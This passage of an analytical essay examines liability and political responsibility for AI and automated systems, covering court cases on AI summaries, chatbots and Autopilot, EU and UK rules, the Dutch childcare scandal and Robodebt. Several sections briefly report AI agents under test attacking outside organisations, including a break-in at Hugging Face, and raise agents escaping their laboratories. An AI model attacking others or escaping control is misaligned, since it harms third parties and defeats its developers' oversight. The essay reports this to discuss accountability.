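The court rejected the argument about checking partly because many readers look only at the headline answer, and the summaries gave them no reason to doubt it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every summary. This seems right, since Google can't easily present the summaries as a way to avoid reading the sources and then rely on people having read them. Checking would also have done little for the publisher, whose customers could simply have gone elsewhere.

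The publishers sought an injunction rather than compensation, and German law does not require fault for an injunction. The judgment therefore reveals little about how blameworthy Google was. Google announced in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). In its statement, it repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

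Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark case that a perfume distributor had brought over AI summaries about imitation scents. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, the Berlin court held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. Grünecker finds this more realistic and worries that the Munich approach could lead companies to suppress too much. The two decisions may be easier to reconcile than they look, since trademark law and the law on false statements have different purposes, and summarising what other websites say is different from adding an accusation that none of them made.

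Schneier welcomes the Munich ruling as an incentive for accuracy. He estimates that if about 10% of the summaries contain mistakes, Google's five trillion searches a year produce 16,000 faulty ones every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower, and most mistakes harm nobody. Even at a lower rate, a rule that makes victims find and report each false statement would leave a lot of harm uncorrected.

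### "The AI acted autonomously"

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from asserting as a defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. If a firm's software and a city's AI agent together cut off an honest claimant, neither the firm nor the city could argue in its defence that the agent had made the decision on its own.

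The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A developer could therefore bring back much of Matthias's argument by claiming that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, rather than that the AI acted autonomously. The statute doesn't create strict liability, so a plaintiff who sues in negligence still has to prove carelessness.

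The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents. The bill may not change many results, since the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rejected a similar argument without such a statute. But it should spare plaintiffs the expense of arguing about whether a machine can be responsible.

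### "The user misused it"

A company may also blame the user, and AB 316 leaves this defence open. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed suit in a California court that August. They allege strict product liability and negligence, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

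In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have parental consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

American product liability law generally excuses a manufacturer only for misuse it could not have foreseen. The terms of use are therefore a weak defence by themselves, because any company that offers a free chatbot to the public can expect teenagers to use it without asking their parents, and some users to be in distress. The EU directive takes the same approach, giving children as an example of users whose behaviour a manufacturer has to anticipate. The messages urging him to seek help are more relevant because they bear on how safely the product was designed.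 But they would count for much less if the parents proved that the chatbot also encouraged him.

Misuse is a better defence for a developer when a user goes to great lengths to defeat a safeguard in a way nobody had thought of. The developer can use this defence only until it learns of the method.

### Leaving the losses with the customer

A contract can assign losses to the customer in advance. In October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

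The bank has a reasonable case, because it neither built the agent nor chose it. But suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $200 electricity bill, and it sends $2,000 to a fraudster. If the bank won't refund her, she can turn to the company that sold her the agent, but its terms may also exclude the loss. The EU directive's ban on such terms wouldn't help her, because it protects only claims under the directive, which doesn't cover lost money. She would have to rely on consumer law, payment law or negligence.

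It would usually make more sense for the seller to bear this loss, because the seller can correct the fault for all its customers at once and insure against a predictable number of mistaken payments. Schneier also sees a commercial reason, since people are unlikely to trust an agent with their money if nobody will take responsibility for what it buys. But the customer should perhaps bear the loss if she switched off a spending limit.

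### The verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide fault between a manufacturer and a careless user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

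Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, which the company had staged, with the message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

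On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

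The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby group, and others have asked the court to vacate the verdict. They object to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

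The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not very convincing, because a share of fault measures the parties' conduct relative to each other, and a company can behave very badly in a crash where the driver behaved worse. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible at all, would justify reversing the award if the court accepts it.

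The division of fault can affect how much money the victims receive. Under Florida law, Tesla pays only its own share of the $129 million, and few drivers could pay the other $86 million. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer whose product was defective would owe the victims the full amount, even if a third party's conduct contributed to the harm. It could then try to recover some of the money from the driver under national law. If the driver could not pay, the manufacturer would bear the loss instead of the people he hit. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so Tesla might have paid less in total in this case.

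Some politicians want to limit such verdicts. A Florida bill would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March, according to the electric-car news site Electrek.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The victims in Florida waited more than six years for a jury to decide who was responsible, and the appeal continues. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle most questions of responsibility before a car goes on the road.

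The government must first authorise a car as self-driving. A company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", then takes responsibility for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still insure the car, maintain it and take over when the car gives adequate warning. A licensed operator must oversee journeys in cars with nobody in charge on board, such as robotaxis.

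A separate Act, passed in 2018, covers compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for a dispute over liability to end. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

This is clearly better than deciding everything after a crash, and it makes it harder to use the person in the driving seat as a moral crumple zone. But it would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot only assists a driver, who remains responsible. The Act instead makes it an offence to market cars like McGee's in terms likely to make people think the cars can drive themselves. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

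The approach also depends on knowing in advance what the machine will do and who will be near it. This is feasible for a car on a public road but much harder for a general-purpose AI agent, which might book a holiday and then edit a hospital's records.

### Proposals after the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked outside organisations, which revived the argument over liability in Europe and the United States.

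In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have made it easier to sue for negligence over harm from AI by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Unlike the product directive, it was not limited to injury and damage to property or data, so it might have helped someone who lost money or suffered discrimination. But victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, and the pedestrians in the robot example would still have borne the $4 million themselves.

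On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive these rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and don't call the charger innovative. She wants an act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

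The division isn't entirely along party lines. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Uuk named Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, among the members of parliament who think the incidents revealed gaps in the law.

Kokalari overlooks the difference between regulating companies and compensating victims. As the Munich court observed, the AI Act gives an injured party only the right to complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws. A company could pay a large fine under the Act without its victims receiving anything. Kokalari could argue more convincingly that national negligence law and the new product directive already compensate people well enough.

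Hugging Face's case suggests that they might not. As a company, it couldn't claim under the product directive. The model that did most of the damage was also an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could argue that it had never placed the model on the market or put it into service. Hugging Face would then have to claim in negligence, though the warning signs OpenAI missed would make that claim fairly strong. A case in which an agent escaped despite its laboratory's care would better test whether Europe needs strict liability.

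According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Limiting the framework to such models would leave small developers free to experiment with harmless ones, which partly answers the worry that liability would discourage innovation. The framework's effect would depend largely on whether victims had to prove carelessness and on who decided what a model was capable of. If finding dangerous abilities in a model made its developer liable, the developer would have a reason not to look too closely for them.

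In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators wants to go further and impose both civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. But civil and criminal liability need different justifications. It can be fair to make even a careful company pay for damage, because it profits from the risk and can insure against it. A criminal conviction also condemns a person, so it would be fair for an executive who ignored repeated warnings but not for one who took every reasonable precaution against the attack.

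Custers and colleagues would let claimants sue more parties by presuming that everyone involved in an AI system is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. They would also recognise partial liability. For example, a party that could see a problem but not solve it would be liable only for failing to report it. The data scientist who noticed a fault, the firm that sold the system and the city that used it could then no longer avoid liability by blaming one another. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that this might discourage innovation. It might also make people reluctant to work on AI systems unless the law placed the liability on their employers.

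## Political responsibility for AI

A court can order the city to repay the claimant, but it usually can't decide whether the city should use software to look for fraud at all, or whether benefits should be so low that one missed payment leads to eviction. Those are political decisions, and people can be politically responsible for them in two ways.

Officials answer to the public, usually through an elected body, for how they use power. If a council uses a software-generated score to choose which benefit claimants' files to review again, it is using its power over those claimants, whoever wrote the software. The head of the benefits office therefore can't refer councillors' questions at a hearing to the supplier. She may not understand the model's inner workings, but councillors can fairly expect her to know what it is for, how often it is wrong and what happens to people when it is.

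Ordinary citizens also share in political responsibility, even if they have done nothing wrong.

### Sharing a duty without sharing guilt

The political theorist Hannah Arendt separated guilt from political responsibility in 1968. Guilt is personal, so it applies only to people who did something wrong. Political responsibility comes from belonging to a community, and people can bear it for things their state did before they were born. Arendt distrusted the claim that all Germans were guilty of Nazi crimes, because if everyone is guilty, nobody in particular is.

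Iris Marion Young kept this distinction but thought membership was the wrong basis for responsibility. On her "social connection model", people share responsibility for an injustice because their actions help to sustain the processes that produce it. Her main example was clothing sweatshops. As Buddeberg explains, people who think only about liability can always find an excuse. Shoppers can say they didn't know about the conditions, managers that they followed orders, and factory owners that they would lose the contract if wages went up. Young wanted to keep liability for those who break the rules and add a duty for everyone involved to help change the processes that cause the injustice.

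Buddeberg finds similar conditions among the people who label data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. They often work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below what they need to live on, and few users know they exist. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe benefits from this arrangement and could join other users in pressing for better pay, even though she isn't guilty of underpaying the workers.

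The benefit claimant is in a structural trap of the same kind. A wrong flag can cost her home because she has no savings, rents are high and any new landlord will want a deposit, and nobody has to break a rule for all of this to be true at once. Young offers four grounds for deciding how much people in different positions should do about it:

- *Power* means influence over the process. The council can change the rule that stops payments, and the firm can change the software for every city it supplies.
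- *Privilege* means benefiting from the arrangement. Well-off taxpayers gain from cheap fraud checks and could afford to pay for better ones.
- *Interest* means having a stake in change. Claimants have the strongest reason to want it and know most about what goes wrong.
- *Collective ability* means already belonging to a group that can act, such as the caseworkers' union or a tenants' association.

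Young gives victims a share of the duty, harsh as that sounds, because reformers who don't hear from them tend to fix the wrong thing. Buddeberg adds that victims often need material support from people with more power. Amsterdam's benefit recipients, for example, could improve Smart Check only because the city had given them a council to speak through.

An obvious objection is that nobody will carry out a duty that everybody shares, since no court enforces it and the taxpayer, the caseworker and the councillor can each wait for the others. Young replies that blame loses its point if it falls on everyone, but a duty to work with others doesn't shrink when more people have it, and each of them can use the four grounds to decide where to start. To those who say that this is the government's job, she answers that governments seldom take on structural injustice unless citizens push them to. The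 philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, whom Buddeberg also discusses, makes the shared duty a little more definite by including the task of making sure that somebody is assigned the work.

Young also thought that others may criticise people who do nothing, but shouldn't blame them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagreed in her foreword to Young's last book, arguing that someone who ignored a duty last year is at fault this year for having ignored it. This seems right, and it helps Young's case. A councillor who has heard about wrongful evictions at every meeting for three years and has never asked about them has done something blameworthy, even if she was innocent at the start.

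### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share were entitled to no allowance at all, and the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, upheld that reading of the law until October 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her share might have to repay the whole €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her a manageable payment plan.

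The tax authority became more aggressive after a 2013 scandal in which criminals had claimed allowances for Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands. When its investigators suspected a childminding agency, they sometimes stopped the allowances of the families who used it without examining each case.

Machine learning was used in only one part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past applications and scored new ones by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and the officials received no information about why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory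 use of nationality data.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also the parliament that had passed such a strict law and the judges who had upheld it. On 15 January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned. Most of its members had never dealt with childcare allowances, so they were clearly taking political responsibility without being personally at fault. The penalty was mild, because Rutte's party came first in an election two months later and he led the next government.

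The victims have waited much longer. Nearly 70,000 parents have had a full assessment, and by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to MPs. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion in compensation. A quick first check had failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all the victims. Courts had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

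Parents can claim separately for further losses, such as a home they had to sell. The cabinet wants to settle these claims by the end of 2027. In September 2026, a foundation that handles many of them was finishing about 300 a month but needed to reach at least 675, according to ANP's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The Council of State had concluded in June that penalty payments no longer made the government decide on time. This may be because taxpayers pay the penalties, rather than the officials who are late.

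Compensating parents quickly has also caused problems. The newspaper NRC found that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims (summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The state secretary in charge, Sandra Palmen, calls this account incorrect. In a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026), she says the old records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded. She refuses to reassess anyone. The government has already accused thousands of honest parents, so it has good reason to prefer paying some people too much to accusing victims again.

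Palmen saw the scandal from inside the tax authority, where she was a lawyer. In 2017 she wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it.

The state's responsibility may also extend to the parents' children. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother, from whom it had reclaimed large sums relating to eight years. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court found that the rules on allowances protect the parent who applies, not her children. But officials could foresee that the family would end up in severe financial trouble, and they had to take the children's interests into account. The court called the case exceptional and said the ruling doesn't cover every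 victim's children. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the state secretary about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, on behalf of three parties in parliament.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that people on benefits reported every fortnight with the yearly total held by the tax office. The software used no machine learning. If someone didn't explain a difference, it divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

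Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150. She reports no income while she is unemployed, which is true. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,300 = A$16,900, or an average of A$650 a fortnight. On that figure, she was entitled to only A$250 in each fortnight of unemployment:

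A$500 − 0.5 × (A$650 − A$150) = A$250.

The scheme would therefore demand 13 × A$250 = A$3,250 from someone who owed nothing.

The yearly averaging was also the legal flaw, because Australian law based the benefit on what a person earned each fortnight, so a yearly average didn't prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful unless parliament changed the law, but ministers approved it as a budget measure the next year and the law stayed the same. The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019. By then it had wrongly taken A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*.

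A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. A minister later quoted to parliament its finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*).

The government cancelled or refunded the debts, and victims who had sued received about A$112 million in 2022. That settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, so their lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who choose a fixed payment should have it by March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The scheme was meant to save money but has cost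 the government more than A$2.4 billion (AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*).

Action against individuals has been slow. In 2024 the public service's own disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) examined how the NACC's head had behaved after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six. The NACC opened an investigation the following April.

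The NACC concluded that two of the six people it investigated over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Withnell was general manager of business integrity at the time, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The NACC also found that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

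The other four included Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began and later prime minister (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The NACC found no corrupt conduct by him. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the law, a finding he rejects. The two findings are compatible because a minister can fail politically by not asking such a question, without the kind of dishonesty that corruption requires.

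### What better software would have changed

People often cite both scandals as examples of what goes wrong when governments automate, so it matters how much a more accurate system would have helped.

| | What it would have changed | What it would have left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch allowances | Fewer correct applications picked out for checks, and perhaps less suspicion of foreign parents | Full repayment for small mistakes, and investigations that treated whole groups of families as suspects |
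| Robodebt | Most of the false debts, if the system had used real fortnightly earnings | Recipients having to disprove old debts, and officials who hid legal problems |

Better software might have made the Dutch scandal worse, because more accurate detection subjects more people to an excessively harsh rule. Suppose 10,000 parents have each received an allowance of €8,000 and made a €200 mistake, and the tax authority reclaims the whole allowance from every parent it catches. It would reclaim €16 million with a poor model that finds 20% of them and €64 million with a good one that finds 80%, although the mistakes found by the good model total only €1.6 million.

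The government's own criteria for recognising victims support the same conclusion, since officials could carry out all the practices they describe with paper files. In her letter, Palmen lists five practices that can show officials were biased against an individual parent: stopping the allowance without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation, not asking for missing information, and cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

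Accuracy mattered more in Australia, because the false debts came directly from a bad estimate of people's earnings. But the software had no bug. Officials had chosen to divide annual earnings by 26 because it was cheaper than asking employers for the real figures. The system would have been more accurate only if someone in charge had cared whether the debts were real.

### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that protect decision-makers from the people their decisions affect. A rule, contract or computer system seems to make the decision, so the person a citizen talks to can't change it and the people who could change it never hear from her. In one of his examples, from 1999, staff of the airline KLM at Amsterdam's airport put 440 live squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived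 without the right papers. The staff were following a government instruction that nobody in the room had the authority to question.

An accountability sink leaves the citizen without a remedy and keeps the organisation from learning that its rule is bad. Robodebt did both. Its first letters didn't give the number of the helpline that dealt with the scheme. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped using the method, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people with the same problem couldn't find out that someone had won.

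Buying software can create an accountability sink even if nobody intends it. Suppose a city buys a system that flags suspicious benefit claims, and a claimant asks her caseworker why her payments stopped. The caseworker says the system flagged her. The caseworker's manager says the threshold came with the product. The purchasing department says it chose the cheapest bid that met the specification, and the firm says it discusses the system only with its customers. All of these answers may be true. The claimant could once have written to the senior official who decided which claims looked suspicious, but nobody has had that job since the city bought the system.

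The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that governments often make policy this way without noticing, because they treat buying a machine learning system like buying office equipment. The same can happen with ordinary software. Danielle Citron, another legal scholar, describes how programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Each rule changed who could get help, and no legislator had voted for any of them.

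Rigid rules do have an advantage, because a caseworker who can't make exceptions can't make them for her friends or for people who threaten her. The city can keep that protection and still let claimants appeal, as long as the person who hears appeals isn't the one who handles the claims. The contract should let that official overrule any score and obtain the firm's test results. If the official also reports to the council each month how many appeals succeeded and why, the council, which can change the rule, will learn about its effects.

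### Who may decide to automate

Even if the city's system were accurate and unbiased, and claimants had a good right of appeal, some people would still object that the city had no right to judge them this way. They would be questioning the system's legitimacy, meaning whether those in charge are entitled to use this kind of power over others.

The philosopher Seth Lazar divides the justification of power into three questions: what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results answer only the first. A stranger who broke into city hall and corrected everyone's benefits would still have no right to do so. Lazar also argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to the people they make decisions about, because citizens can't authorise or restrain a use of power they have no way of understanding. A claimant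 whose benefits stop needs to know why, but neighbours who have never claimed benefits also need to know enough about the system behind the decision to judge whether their city should have it.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. The paper identifies seven recurring flaws, such as data that doesn't match the setting where people use the system, and little chance to contest the result. It argues that together these flaws undermine the systems' claim to legitimacy, so developers and officials should have to show that a particular system avoids them.

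People's lives are hard to predict. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about some 4,000 families to predict outcomes such as whether a family would be evicted. The best models were only slightly better than a simple one that used four facts. Stronger models and richer data may improve on that, but many evictions depend on events that happen after the prediction is made.

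This criticism only partly applies to the city's system, because the system looks for fraud that has already happened. The claimant can prove the score wrong with a payslip. If the city instead stopped payments to people who seemed likely to commit fraud next year, no document could clear her, and she would lose money over something she might never do. That would be much harder to justify, however accurate the predictions were.

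An elected council has a good reply to some of these objections. Councils already make contested decisions about people's lives, and voters can remove them. Caseworkers working alone might wrongly stop 1,500 people's payments a year, while an accurate system with a phone call before each suspension might wrongly stop 300. A council that refused the system on principle would then need a very strong principle to justify wrongly stopping 1,200 more people's payments each year. European data protection law leaves room for this view. It generally restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but lets a country authorise them by law if that law also protects those people's rights and interests.

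But both scandals show that a vote isn't enough. Australian ministers approved Robodebt after officials had kept the legal problem from cabinet, and ministers couldn't properly authorise something they didn't understand. They also lacked the authority, because only parliament could change how the law measured income. The Dutch parliament had the authority to pass its strict law, but the law ruined thousands of families who had little influence over it. So the council's reply works only if the council has seen the error rates and the legal advice, the law permits the scheme, and claimants have had a real chance to object beforehand. The council should also be able to stop the scheme, which means not signing a ten-year contract or dismissing everyone who knows how to do the work by hand.

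### Companies that nobody elected

The companies that develop the most advanced AI make decisions that greatly affect the public, but voters can't remove the people who make those decisions. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

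The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, and they cite cyberattacks by AI agents, the best known being the break-in at Hugging Face in July. They say they have had to divert money from their other work to deal with these dangers, which matters because a plaintiff normally has to show some loss of its own. In their complaint, they also object that the companies treat the development of unsafe products as "inevitable", much as Nissenbaum objected to software firms treating bugs as inevitable.

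Some of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk has said that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". These statements are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but weaker evidence that any one company's next model will cause harm, because they concern AI as a whole over many years.

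None of the companies immediately responded to requests for comment, though some leading AI executives had already said they would support slowing down. In court, the companies could argue that a law about unfair business practices was never meant to settle the future of a technology, and that one judge in San Francisco shouldn't decide it for everyone. They could also say that developers elsewhere would carry on if they stopped. The suit names five companies, so none of them can complain that it alone would have to stop while the other four went ahead, but an order from a California court wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory.

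The companies have a fair point about who should decide, but it also counts against them, because a question too important for a judge seems too important for five boards of directors as well. The plaintiffs want the courts to act partly because Congress has not yet regulated the technology. Under Young's model, the companies' power and profits give them a large share of the duty to help change that, for example by supporting binding rules rather than lobbying against them. Their customers and employees have a smaller share.

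A legislature would also be better equipped for the task than a court. A judge can order the companies to stop, but can't fund inspectors or negotiate with other governments. Congress can fund inspectors and press the president to negotiate. Democrats, who stressed the need to regulate AI, won control of Congress nine days before the nonprofits sued.
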